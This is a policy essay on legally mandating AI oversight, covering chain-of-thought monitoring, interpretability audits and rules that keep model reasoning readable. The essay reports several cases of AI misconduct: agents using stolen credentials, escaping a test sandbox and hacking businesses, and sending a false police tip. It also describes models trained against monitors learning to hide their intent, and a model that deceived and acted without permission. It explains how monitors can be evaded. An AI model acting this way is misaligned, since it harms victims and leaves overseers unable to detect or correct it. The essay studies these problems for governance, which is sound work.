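In April 2025, Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers should hurry to build something like an MRI scan for AI models, which would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. But he thought it made no sense to mandate such checks, "at least at this stage", because the method was too undeveloped to make clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

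Amodei runs a company that such a law would bind, so he had an interest in this conclusion. He also had an interest in the opposite conclusion, because Anthropic had invested more in interpretability than most of its rivals and would have found a mandate easier to satisfy. The argument doesn't depend on his motives. If nobody can say what a developer must do to comply, the law will either require nothing or leave an official to invent a requirement.

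His premise is no longer true of every interpretability tool. A legislature could now require developers to run probes for specified kinds of misuse and report the probes' error rates on examples chosen by a regulator. Google's and Anthropic's experience suggests that large companies could do this at a bearable cost. The stronger objection to such a law is that a text classifier might work as well, which is a reason to set a maximum error rate and let developers choose the tool.

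The premise still holds for the scan Amodei had in mind. Legislators could order developers to "examine the model for hidden goals using interpretability", but they couldn't define what would count as a thorough search or a passing result. *AuditBench* suggests that a developer might find more by spending its time on ordinary questioning. OpenAI has a strong reason to want an alternative to CoT monitoring after its results with Astra, but in September 2026 it listed activation monitoring among the methods it was still investigating.

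CoT monitoring is in between. A law could require developers to run a monitor on everything their agents do with tools, let the monitor read the agents' reasoning, and have someone respond to the alarms. An inspector could check all of that. But the law couldn't yet specify how much the monitor must catch, because developers have no common test, and a figure that was reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol might have been out of reach for Astra two months later.

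## Would a mandate preserve chain-of-thought monitoring or spoil it?

A legal minimum for how much a monitor must catch would also affect how developers train their models. If such a minimum had applied when Astra's score fell, OpenAI could have held the model back or trained it differently. It could also have trained the model to write reasoning that scored better but revealed no more than before. Whether a mandate preserves or spoils chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring therefore depends mostly on what it requires developers to do.

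### Three rules that sound alike

People who want the law to protect CoT monitoring may mean any of three rules. A *monitoring rule* requires developers to run a monitor on their models' reasoning and respond to its alarms. A *preservation rule* requires them to keep building models whose reasoning a monitor can use. An *appearance rule* requires the reasoning itself to be acceptable, for example by penalising developers when it contains plans to deceive someone.

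Suppose an agent writes, "This password is probably stolen, but I'll use it anyway", and then uses it. Under a monitoring rule, the developer has complied if the monitor flags the passage and someone acts on the alarm. Under a preservation rule, the passage is a good sign, because it shows that the agent's reasoning still reveals what it is doing. Under an appearance rule, the passage is a violation. The easiest way to prevent another one is to train the agent not to write such things, but it may still go on using stolen passwords.

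A developer can also obey one rule while defeating the purpose of another. It can satisfy a monitoring rule by running a monitor on a model that writes almost nothing, or satisfy a preservation rule with a model that writes clear English nobody reads. OpenAI was roughly in the second position in July, when its agents were writing down their plans and no monitor was running.

Hardly anybody proposes requiring a model's chain of thought to look innocent, but legislators could create such a rule by accident. If they required a monitor and then fined developers for every alarm, or published a ranking of companies by number of alarms, developers would have a reason to make the reasoning look innocent.

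### Why the tool could disappear

Chain-of-thought monitoring is available only while developers build models that reason in text. A carmaker that leaves stability control out of this year's cars can add it to next year's, but a developer that has trained a model to reason in internal numbers would have to train another model to make the reasoning readable. If lawmakers leave this choice to developers, the technique may no longer be available when lawmakers want to require it.

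Korbak and colleagues describe several ways a model's reasoning could become harder to monitor without anyone intending it. If training rewards only right answers, nothing in particular keeps the model's reasoning in ordinary English. If training also rewards short reasoning, the model may skip steps that a monitor needs to see. New designs could let a model carry its reasoning from one step to the next without words. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak calls such designs probably the most worrying threat.

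Models that reason in internal numbers instead of text are tempting because text carries little information from one step to the next. A model that chooses one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 passes at most about 18 bits to its next step. A list of 10,000 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, could carry 160,000 bits. Most of that capacity might be useless, but a model that could use even a little of it might reason better with the same amount of compute.

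*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) describes the result as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models readable, but each may give up that readability for fear that a competitor will do so first.

### The size of the tax

The monitorability tax includes the extra computing power a developer uses, the more capable designs it passes up, and the training methods it avoids because they would make the reasoning less informative. Delaney and colleagues compare this tax with what society gains from monitorability, and choose the remedy accordingly. If the tax is low, developers could agree among themselves to keep their models readable. If it is too high for that, a state or national government could require monitorable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models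 without it. If a national rule would drive research abroad or let foreign companies pull ahead, governments would need an international agreement. If the tax exceeds the whole benefit to society, presumably no rule would be justified.

Nobody knows how much efficiency models lose by keeping their reasoning readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's three authors, says that nobody can know until opaque models overtake readable ones. In a survey for the report, a miscellaneous group of technical AI safety people estimated how much more efficient opaque reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. The post suggests that coordination will probably fail if opaque reasoning is more than about three times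 as efficient.

If opaque reasoning were ten times as efficient, work that cost a developer $100 million with an opaque model would cost $1 billion with a readable one. A company would be unlikely to pay that voluntarily for long. But the tenfold figure is a poor basis for legislation because it is an average of guesses about a technology that no frontier developer has confirmed using.

Legislators could measure the tax reliably only after somebody had built the kind of model that the rule is meant to prevent, and by then developers might have organised their research around such models. If legislators act earlier, they can't know how large the tax will be. The tax isn't fixed, though. According to the post, DeepSeek put a lot of effort into making the reasoning of its R1 model more readable, which suggests that developers can improve legibility if they want to.

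### A game between two developers

A simple game with two developers shows when they need a rule. Suppose a developer gains 3 points by switching to a model with opaque reasoning. The switch also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry through lawsuits, bans and lost customers. This added risk takes 2 points from each developer, including the one that switched.

If both stay readable, each gets 0. If only one becomes opaque, it gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the other gets −2. If both become opaque, each gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

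A developer is better off making its model's reasoning opaque, whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival keeps its own model's reasoning readable, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival doesn't. So both choose opacity and get −1, when both could have had 0. A rule binding both would leave them better off, and they might well ask for one.

The answer depends on the size of the gain. In each pair below, the first number is for developer A and the second for developer B.

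| Gain from going opaque | Both readable | Only A opaque | Both opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 3, −2 | 1, 1 |

With a gain of 1, a developer that goes opaque is worse off even if its rival stays readable, so self-interest makes a rule unnecessary. With a gain of 5, both developers prefer that both be opaque, since each then gets 1 instead of 0. A rule would make them both worse off, so only harm to outsiders could justify it. Each developer that goes opaque adds 5 − 4 = 1 to the two companies' combined total, so a rule is worth having if each opaque developer also does more than 1 of expected harm to everyone else.

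With two developers, a rule is in their common interest when the gain from going opaque is between 2 and 4. With five developers, if each one that goes opaque still lowers every developer's payoff by 2, the range is 2 to 10. As more companies reach the frontier, each one's decision harms more of them, so they have more to gain from a common rule.

These results assume that developers judge the risk correctly. A developer that mistakenly estimates its own share of the risk at 0.5 will go opaque for a gain of 1, end up worse off, and harm its rival by 2. A rule might then be useful even in the cases at the top of the table.

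The game also shows why Delaney and colleagues need three kinds of remedy. A promise between developers changes nothing unless breaking it carries a penalty. With a gain of 3, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to keep both developers readable, and losing a good reputation might be a large enough penalty. With a gain of 5, the penalty has to exceed 3. A national rule can impose that penalty, but if the rule binds only A while B works in another country, A gets −2, its worst result, and B gets 3, so A will complain to its government.

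Breaking a promise might not hurt a company enough to deter it. Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that a company can get out of a commitment it has published in a blog post. His example was Anthropic's safety policy, which began with strong commitments, many of which Anthropic later replaced with weaker wording. Shah thinks the change was an improvement because the original wording was a mistake. He may be right, but a rival couldn't have relied on the original promise.

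OpenAI's release of Astra is the nearest thing to a real test. The company disclosed that the model was much less monitorable than its predecessor, drew considerable criticism, including from a US senator, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability. This seems right, although Astra's shorter chains of thought could be a by-product of greater capability rather than something OpenAI chose for its own gain. The criticism also came because OpenAI had published the results, so a competitor might learn to publish less.

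A monitoring rule by itself could make matters worse. Suppose a developer would gain 1.5 by switching to an opaque model, which is too little to persuade it, and the law then requires a monitor that costs 1 to run. If the rule covers only written reasoning, a developer whose model writes none avoids that cost. The gain from switching rises to 2.5, which is enough to persuade both developers. Legislators could prevent this by also requiring a monitor for agents' actions, so that developers with opaque models would have to pay for monitoring too.

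### Proposals for keeping reasoning readable

Several researchers have proposed ways to preserve monitorability, and their proposals differ mainly in how much a developer would have to prove. In Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and two colleagues focus on disclosure and want companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, which is roughly how much reasoning a model can do between steps that people can read. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Including prototypes is sensible because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has built a product on it.

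Outside evaluators would verify these reports without having to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to alert them to misreporting. This is weaker than an inspection, since an employee may be mistaken or afraid to speak, but companies regard the designs as valuable secrets and are much more likely to accept interviews.

Greenblatt and colleagues would also have outsiders review the evidence about each model's monitorability, perhaps every six months. In one kind of test, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then see whether it can do the harmful one without a monitor noticing. They first just tell the model to avoid detection, then try harder to bring out the ability, because a model that fails at first may still be capable of it. Each company would also publish a policy stating which designs it thinks would reduce monitorability,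 what evidence would show that a design is harmless, and how it would weigh monitorability against performance.

None of this would stop a company from building an opaque model. Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan go further in their essay *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026). According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan want to preserve transparent designs through developer commitments or potentially regulation, and to subject training practices to more scrutiny. A developer that departed from CoT reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor.

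That would move the burden of proof to the developer. Redwood's proposal would let outsiders learn that monitorability had fallen and complain about it, whereas Shah and Dragan's would require a developer with a new kind of model to show that it hadn't fallen. The wording of such a rule would matter a great deal. OpenAI could hardly have shown this for Astra, given its test results, but it might have argued that a model which still writes a chain of thought had not departed from CoT reasoning.

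O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal argument in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability by making their models harder for people to scrutinise. They begin with the incidents of 2026, which extended well beyond Hugging Face. Agents from Anthropic, for example, sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

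Readable reasoning makes developers easier to hold accountable, a benefit they have little reason to consider. If an agent's reasoning mentions that a password it used was stolen, the victim has evidence of what went wrong, and a court can ask why nobody stopped the agent. Without readable reasoning, the developer can more easily call the episode an accident. That loss of accountability harms the victim rather than the developer, so it could justify a rule even if every developer preferred to be opaque.

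Some steps are worth taking however large the tax turns out to be. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results with each model, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of designs in case current methods disappear. Developers may not resist much of this. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team reports a tentative industry consensus that chains of thought are worth preserving. But that is easy to agree on before anyone knows how much money developers could make by giving them up.

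### Teaching a model to look innocent

The main fear about a mandate is that developers would train their models' reasoning to pass the monitor. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising reasoning that shows intent to misbehave can lead a model to hide that intent while it continues to misbehave.

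The published figures could improve while the danger grew. Suppose a developer's agents misbehave 100 times a month and their reasoning reveals it in 90 of those cases. The developer then trains the model to avoid triggering alarms. Misbehavior falls to 60 cases a month, but the reasoning now reveals only 20 of them. Alarms have fallen by 78 percent, while undetected cases have risen from 10 to 40.

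This objection defeats a rule about how the chain of thought must look. Such a rule rewards the developer for removing the evidence, and it is unnecessary because the law can penalise the agent's actions instead of its reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show chains of thought to users, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation, because a company that publishes its models' reasoning may come under pressure to make it "look safe" and avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. Even a harmless-sounding law requiring companies to publish raw reasoning could therefore make that reasoning less reliable for monitoring.

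Davies and Bearman recommend that developers show users a summary of the chain of thought and give the raw text only to monitors and qualified outsiders. A company then has less reason to tidy up the raw text. Some pressure would remain, since the company would still want to make a good impression on a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer who reads it.

The objection applies less to a monitoring rule than to an appearance rule, but it still applies. Stopping an agent to investigate an alarm puts no pressure on the model's reasoning, but staff will also want to fix whatever caused the alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers keep using a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training, they may gradually favor models that don't set it off, even if they never train a model on the monitor's verdicts.

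Legislators could forbid developers to train on the reasoning. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) already asks developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice", but a law to the same effect would be very hard to enforce. Davies and Bearman call training pressure on the reasoning the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but they give it the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, for how easily an outsider could verify it. An outright ban might also be too broad. Google DeepMind's team has developed a framework for working out when developers can train on the reasoning without much risk to its legibility.

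Another worry is that a mandate would alert models to monitoring, because their training data would mention it. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that its reasoning models had trouble controlling their chains of thought even when it told them they were being monitored. Astra has substantially more control over its chain of thought, so that finding is no longer reassuring. But training data will include discussions of monitoring with or without a mandate, because developers write about it constantly. This worry is therefore only a weak reason to avoid a mandate, though it is a reason to monitor agents' actions as well.

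### Gaming the score

If a law sets a minimum score, developers will try to raise the score, and improving the model is only one way of doing that. This objection applies mainly to preservation rules, because they have to define "monitorable" as something an official can measure.

A developer could raise a monitor's measured detection rate just by choosing the test. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of blatant misbehavior and 40 percent of subtle misbehavior. On a test with equal numbers of each, it catches 67.5 percent. If nine cases in ten are blatant, it catches 89.5 percent. The developer may go from failing to passing without changing the model or the monitor.

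Legibility scores have a similar weakness. A developer could train its model to write tidy explanations that have little to do with how it reaches its answers. The model would then score well for readability and badly for faithfulness. Davies and Bearman think requiring several measures helps here, since a developer that games one and neglects another will report results that look inconsistent. They also leave the choice of tests to developers, which makes it harder to prepare for a particular test in advance.

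This is a good reply if the rule only requires disclosure, but a weaker one if the rule sets a minimum, because a minimum means little when each company chooses its own test. A regulator would need common tests, preferably with cases that developers hadn't seen. That is feasible in principle. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports tests that OpenAI ran on its own models and on three from other developers, whose full reasoning it could read. A regulator could do the same if the law gave it access to raw reasoning, but it would have to keep writing new cases as developers learned what the old ones looked like.

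Gaming is a smaller problem if a monitoring rule requires developers only to run a monitor and respond promptly, because they have no score to raise. But a developer could still comply by running a very weak monitor that rarely interrupts anyone.

### False assurance

People may conclude that nothing is wrong when a monitor raises no alarm. Korbak and colleagues warn against this because innocent-looking text is not strong evidence that a model is safe when it can do the task without writing out its reasoning. A legal requirement could make the mistake more common, since executives and customers may take compliance as proof of safety.

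This objection applies most directly to a monitoring rule, and its force depends on how good the monitor is. Suppose 2 in every 100 agent runs involve serious misbehavior, and a monitor catches 60 percent of it in time for staff to intervene. That leaves 0.8 cases per 100 runs. If the developer feels so safe that it doubles its runs to 200, 1.6 cases get through instead of the original 2, so the public is still slightly better off. If the monitor catches only 20 percent, doubling the runs raises the number from 2 to 3.2. The monitor has to catch half of the misbehavior to offset the extra runs.

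The Frontier Model Forum replies that monitoring should be one layer among several and shouldn't replace other safeguards. This is correct as advice to engineers but incomplete as a defence of a mandate, because a firm with a limited budget may fund the layer the law requires by cutting one it doesn't. Still, the risk of false assurance is a poor argument against any monitoring. An alarm from a weak monitor can be valuable, as one might have been in July, even if the absence of an alarm proves very little.

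Preservation rules can also falsely reassure inspectors, because a model may write pages of clear reasoning but do its most important thinking elsewhere. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to see relevant details of a model's design along with its reasoning. A rule about how the reasoning looks is worse, because it gives developers a reason to produce text that reassures inspectors.

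### Lock-in

A preservation rule written around today's models could prevent developers from replacing them with something safer. American law created a similar problem when it kept requiring scrubbers on new power plants after cleaner coal had become a good alternative. A monitoring rule that names chains of thought poses a milder version of the problem, since it may keep developers paying for a monitor that no longer detects much.

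Korbak and colleagues give an example of what a rigid rule might block. Rewarding a model for sound reasoning steps as well as for right answers might make it behave much better, but it might also make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. If the improvement were dramatic and the loss small, a developer might be right to accept the trade, but a strict preservation rule would forbid it. They call this plausible but far from clear.

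Shah objects to firm commitments because safety researchers change their minds. Two or three years before his interview, he says, many of them wanted to add papers about AI safety to models' training data so that the models could help with the research. Now they tend to want such papers left out, because a model could learn from them to act like the malicious AIs they describe, or learn which safeguards to expect. If a law had required developers to include the papers, they would have had to keep doing so after experts had come to think it harmful.

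This is a strong argument against writing particular training methods into law, but legislators could still require that models remain monitorable and let developers choose the design. Opaque serial depth makes this more practical because researchers can calculate it for different kinds of model. Google DeepMind's team has applied its ideas about transparency to a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it instead of writing one token after another. Shah and Dragan's later proposal also allows new designs if the developer can show that they are no harder to monitor, so it is more consistent with Shah's objection to commitments than it first appears.

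But nobody has shown that such a measure captures everything that matters. Greenblatt and colleagues call opaque serial depth an incomplete guide to whether agents can communicate in ways people can't read. They note that agents could share some of their internal numbers directly with only a small increase in depth. A law based on depth alone might permit a design that would have made the message board in the July incident unreadable.

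A preservation rule may also be useful for only a short time. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, Shah's median estimate was that CoT monitoring would last another four or five years. Shah made that estimate before Astra, which is a reason to expect a shorter period. If a rule took two years to pass and take effect, it might provide two or three years of benefit. Those years could be valuable, because researchers could study increasingly capable models while the models' reasoning was still readable.

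*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* raises a more troubling possibility, that a rule could hold back opaque models for a few years and then collapse. Developers would rush to apply large amounts of computing power to the newly legal designs, and capabilities could jump. If opaque reasoning is ten times as efficient and ordinary progress improves efficiency threefold a year, the end of the rule would deliver roughly two years of progress almost at once, in models that nobody had learned to monitor. If opaque reasoning is only twice as efficient, the jump would amount to less than eight months of progress. The post still leans towards trying to preserve readable reasoning but treats this risk as real.

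## What should be shown before a tool is required, and what other rules are possible?

A rule about monitoring could backfire or outlive its usefulness, so its supporters need a way to judge it before it passes. Public-health officials have faced a similar problem for decades in deciding which tests to offer a whole population and when to make people accept a measure they don't want. Their answers apply fairly well to AI.

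### Two tests from public health

In the 1960s laboratories were learning to automate many blood tests, which made it tempting to screen everyone for everything. James Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (1968) for the World Health Organization. They thought catching disease early was simple in principle but hard to do well. They proposed ten criteria for a screening programme, each of which has a counterpart for an AI tool.

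| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Question about an AI tool |
|---|---|
| The disease is an important health problem | Is the harm serious? |
| Doctors have an accepted treatment | Does anyone know what to do when the tool finds something? |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | Does the developer have enough staff to investigate alarms? |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Does the alarm come before the damage? |
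| The test is suitable | How much does the tool miss, and how often is it wrong? |
| The population finds the test acceptable | Do the people whose words the tool reads accept it? |
| Doctors understand how the disease develops | What happens if nobody acts on a finding? |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Which findings should stop a run or a release? |
| The cost is in proportion to other medical spending | Would the money prevent more harm elsewhere? |
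| Screening continues over time | Will the developer repeat the check as its models change? |

The July incident had a recognisable early stage, the agents' message board. Staff found it about two weeks before the break-in but let the run continue, and a better detector wouldn't have changed that decision.

Wilson and Jungner had in mind programmes that people could decline. James Childress, Ruth Faden and colleagues (2002) dealt with compulsion in *Public Health Ethics*. They proposed five conditions that a health measure should meet before it overrides something people value, such as their liberty or privacy:

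1. Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh what the measure overrides.
3. Necessity: no other approach would achieve the goal without overriding it. If paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment works as well as detaining them, officials shouldn't detain them.
4. Least infringement: officials choose the least restrictive and least intrusive version.
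5. Public justification: officials explain their reasons to the people affected.

For an AI tool, effectiveness means that requiring its use would reduce harm, which is a stronger claim than that the tool works in a test. Least infringement concerns how many firms the rule covers, how much private text the tool reads and how long the rule lasts. The conditions were written for patients who might lose their freedom, and a company forced to run an unwanted program loses much less. A legislature can therefore apply them a little loosely to a developer, but it should apply them strictly where the rule lets somebody read private conversations.

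### Who has to prove it?

Childress and colleagues say that officials who prefer detention to payment must show why they need detention. Applied to AI, this puts the burden of proof on the legislature, and there are good reasons for that. A mandate binds careful firms along with careless ones, and a mistaken mandate can last for over a decade, as the scrubber rule did. Almost any activity could also conceivably cause irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a demand to prove safety first, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, including regulation. For example, nobody can prove that a rule on monitoring written reasoning won't push developers towards models that write none.

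People who would put the burden of proof on developers can point to asbestos. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing it. The law required the agency to show that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk adequately. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency hadn't shown this. Congress dropped the least-burdensome test in 2016, and the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 2024. Least infringement is a sensible principle, but requiring the agency to prove it had been met kept a known carcinogen on sale for decades.

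Irreversibility also strengthens the case for testing before release. Suppose a new kind of model would be worth $2 billion to everyone concerned, but there is a 10 percent chance that its agents would do $15 billion of damage that nobody could undo. Releasing it immediately yields an average of $2 billion − 0.1 × $15 billion = $0.5 billion, so it looks worthwhile. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce that value by $400 million, the developer could wait and release the model only if it proved safe. That would yield an average of 0.9 × $1.6 billion = $1.44 billion.

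If the developer could instead withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, having lost only $1 billion, going ahead at once would yield 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion = $1.7 billion, and the test would no longer be worth the wait. Waiting also has no value if a year of work would leave everyone as unsure as before. So the argument supports putting the burden on the developer only where the harm is hard to reverse and some test could resolve the uncertainty.

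The legislature and the developer should share the burden of proof, because the dispute covers different kinds of fact. A legislature can investigate whether requiring a tool would reduce harm across an industry. The developer knows how its next model differs from the last one, which others could learn only at great expense. It seems fair to make the legislature show that the requirement would reduce harm and the developer show how its new model differs, and to ask more of the developer when its next step would be hard to reverse.

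### Monitoring every internal agent that uses tools

Suppose a law made frontier developers run a CoT monitor on every agent they use internally that has access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Most of the evidence that this would work comes from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out the evaluations behind the break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. A rule based on what an agent can do is harder to get wrong than one based on somebody's list of risky activities.

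OpenAI has also replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that could pause the session. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is modest evidence because the company chose the cases and graded the misses itself, but it tests the right thing, a monitor that can intervene. OpenAI has also proposed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Given what happened in June, a statute should probably apply the same requirement to all monitored agents.

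*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, gives a less favourable assessment. It classes CoT monitorability as deployable now, although a second rater placed it one step further from readiness. It also considers twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model. It rates the method as adequate against two of the twelve, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. A developer that wants its own monitor to work faces few of these adversaries. They matter more if the developer wants to fool an inspector, so the inspector should plant test cases and not rely on the developer's logs.

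The running cost of monitoring depends on how much activity an expensive model reviews. OpenAI uses classifiers to pick out suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on running internal agents, and having a capable monitor review everything would cost another $50 million. If a simple classifier screens everything for $2 million and passes on 5 percent, the capable monitor costs only $2.5 million, for a total of $4.5 million. But screening also reduces detection. If the classifier passes on 90 percent of the bad cases and the capable monitor recognises 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent. This still looks proportionate for a company whose agents could break into other people's servers.

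Internal agents mostly read the company's own code and documents, so monitoring them would take little privacy from the public. Employees could lose more, because an agent's reasoning may quote a private message or a draft complaint to a regulator. The rule could limit what the monitor searches for and who sees the flagged passages. Monitoring customers' agents would intrude more. Ansari records that in May 2026 OpenAI kept customers' logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, but let approved customers choose to have none kept. A law requiring a stored record of every session would take this choice away from a hospital or a law firm. A monitor that reads the text, raises any alarm and then deletes the rest would intrude less, but investigators would have less to examine later.

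Necessity is the hardest condition for this rule to meet, because OpenAI already does what the rule would require. A law could instead make developers disclose how much of their agents' activity they monitor, and embarrassment might lead them to monitor more. But a disclosure rule would leave a gap in place until the developer chose to close it, and the July gap caused a break-in before it was closed. To meet the public justification condition, a legislature could publish the incident reports and explain why it chose to require monitoring instead of tighter sandboxes.

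A small company that builds on another developer's model often can't see the model's raw reasoning, so it should be exempt or have to monitor only actions. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, can monitor the agents its own staff use, like any other developer. But after release, anyone can run the model without a monitor, and a rule on internal use doesn't prevent that.

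This rule is justified for frontier developers if it covers agents' actions as well as their reasoning and requires developers to respond to alarms. If evidence showed that monitors that see only actions catch as much of the serious harm as monitors that also see reasoning, the legislature should require monitoring but not access to the reasoning.

### An interpretability audit before release

A law could instead forbid developers to release a frontier model until specialists had searched its internal computations for hidden goals. Nobody can yet say what a thorough search would include, so it would be hard to show that the required search is effective. The rule also fits poorly with Wilson and Jungner's criterion that there should be an accepted treatment for the condition being screened for. If auditors found a pattern that looked like an intention to deceive, the developer might not know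 how to remove it, and training against the pattern might only teach the model to represent it differently.

A regulator might learn little from even a fairly good audit. Suppose one frontier model in 20 has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit flags half of those models but also wrongly flags one clean model in ten. Among 1,000 models, the audit would flag 25 of the 50 with a hidden goal and 95 of the 950 clean ones, so about four out of five flagged models would be clean. A model that passed would still have a 2.8 percent chance of having a hidden goal, compared with 5 percent before the audit. That reduction is useful, but probably less useful than the public would think on hearing that a model had "passed".

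Behavioral tests, a milder method, have already stopped a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the tests found more deception than in GPT-6 Astra and a tendency to go ahead without permission, according to an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The tests didn't need to show why the model behaved this way. A supporter of audits can answer that a model with a hidden goal might behave perfectly in such tests, which is when an internal search would be useful. This is a real gap in behavioral testing, but its existence doesn't show that today's tools can fill it.

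An audit would intrude very little on users, since auditors can use artificial conversations, but more on developers, who would have to give outsiders close access to their most valuable property. It could also delay releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor, and a three-week audit would have taken up most of that time. Mowshowitz thinks the release cycle is too fast, so the delay might be a benefit, but a legislature that wants slower releases can require them without an audit.

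Few small firms could hire the specialists. The case for requiring an audit before release is stronger for open-weight models in that their developers can't recall them. But it is weaker in that outsiders can continue the search for years after release, and anyone can retrain the model so that the original audit no longer describes it.

OpenAI's position on compulsory checks is mixed. On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities. Two weeks later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the company said its proposed international standards were not meant to become a licensing system or a mandatory check before release. Each government would decide whether to make them law. These positions are compatible, but they leave it unclear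 which duties OpenAI would accept in practice.

A compulsory audit isn't justified yet, but a blind trial could change that. Auditors would examine a mixture of clean models and models with hidden goals, without knowing which were which or whether any had hidden goals. If they could reliably tell the models apart, and did clearly better than people who only questioned the models, the audit would have a defined method and a known error rate. Until then, legislators could require developers to report what interpretability work they did on each model and what they found.

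### No less monitorable designs without a substitute

The most ambitious proposal would forbid an architecture that lowers monitorability unless the developer shows an equally good substitute. Part of its appeal is that a developer may find it very hard to return to a readable design after reorganising its research around an opaque one. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes most sense when a choice is this hard to reverse.

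OpenAI has accepted something close to this in principle. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested in an essay eight days earlier that developers agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

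OpenAI's trigger would be capability, whereas the proposed ban depends on architecture. A model can become harder to monitor without any change in architecture, just by getting better at reasoning without writing the steps down. A rule would therefore work better if the trigger were a fall in monitorability, whatever the cause.

"Equally good" also needs a definition. Drug companies have a similar problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. They fix a margin in advance and run a trial large enough to rule out a bigger difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of misbehavior that monitors catch with the old and new designs, and *d* is the margin, the number of cases needed for each design is roughly

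*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

With the two numbers at the start, a design that is worse by the whole margin has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, and one that is just as good has an 80 percent chance. If both detection rates are 90 percent and the margin is 5 percentage points, each design must be tested on about 560 cases of misbehavior. A large developer could construct that many artificial cases, though they might not resemble what its agents do in real work. The rule would also need a fixed baseline. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, detection could fall from 90 to 80 percent over five models that each lost 2 points.

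Whether the rule is proportionate depends on the monitorability tax, which nobody knows. The rule is easier to justify as necessary, because a developer that fears its rivals may give up readable reasoning even if it would rather keep it, and disclosure didn't stop the release of Astra. Legislators could limit the infringement by allowing small research prototypes and applying the rule before a large training run, when a developer can still change course cheaply. The results of a test under the rule would be fairly easy to publish and explain, and users would lose no privacy because the test needs no real conversations.

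The burden would fall most heavily on newcomers. A small firm might have a new architecture that is safer but lack the money to prove that it is. An exemption for models well below the frontier would help, as would a shared set of test cases. The exception for a good substitute would be of little use to developers of open-weight models. A developer can offer a substitute for readable reasoning, such as a probe, but can't make the people who download the model use it, and Ansari notes that retraining can remove safeguards built into the model itself.

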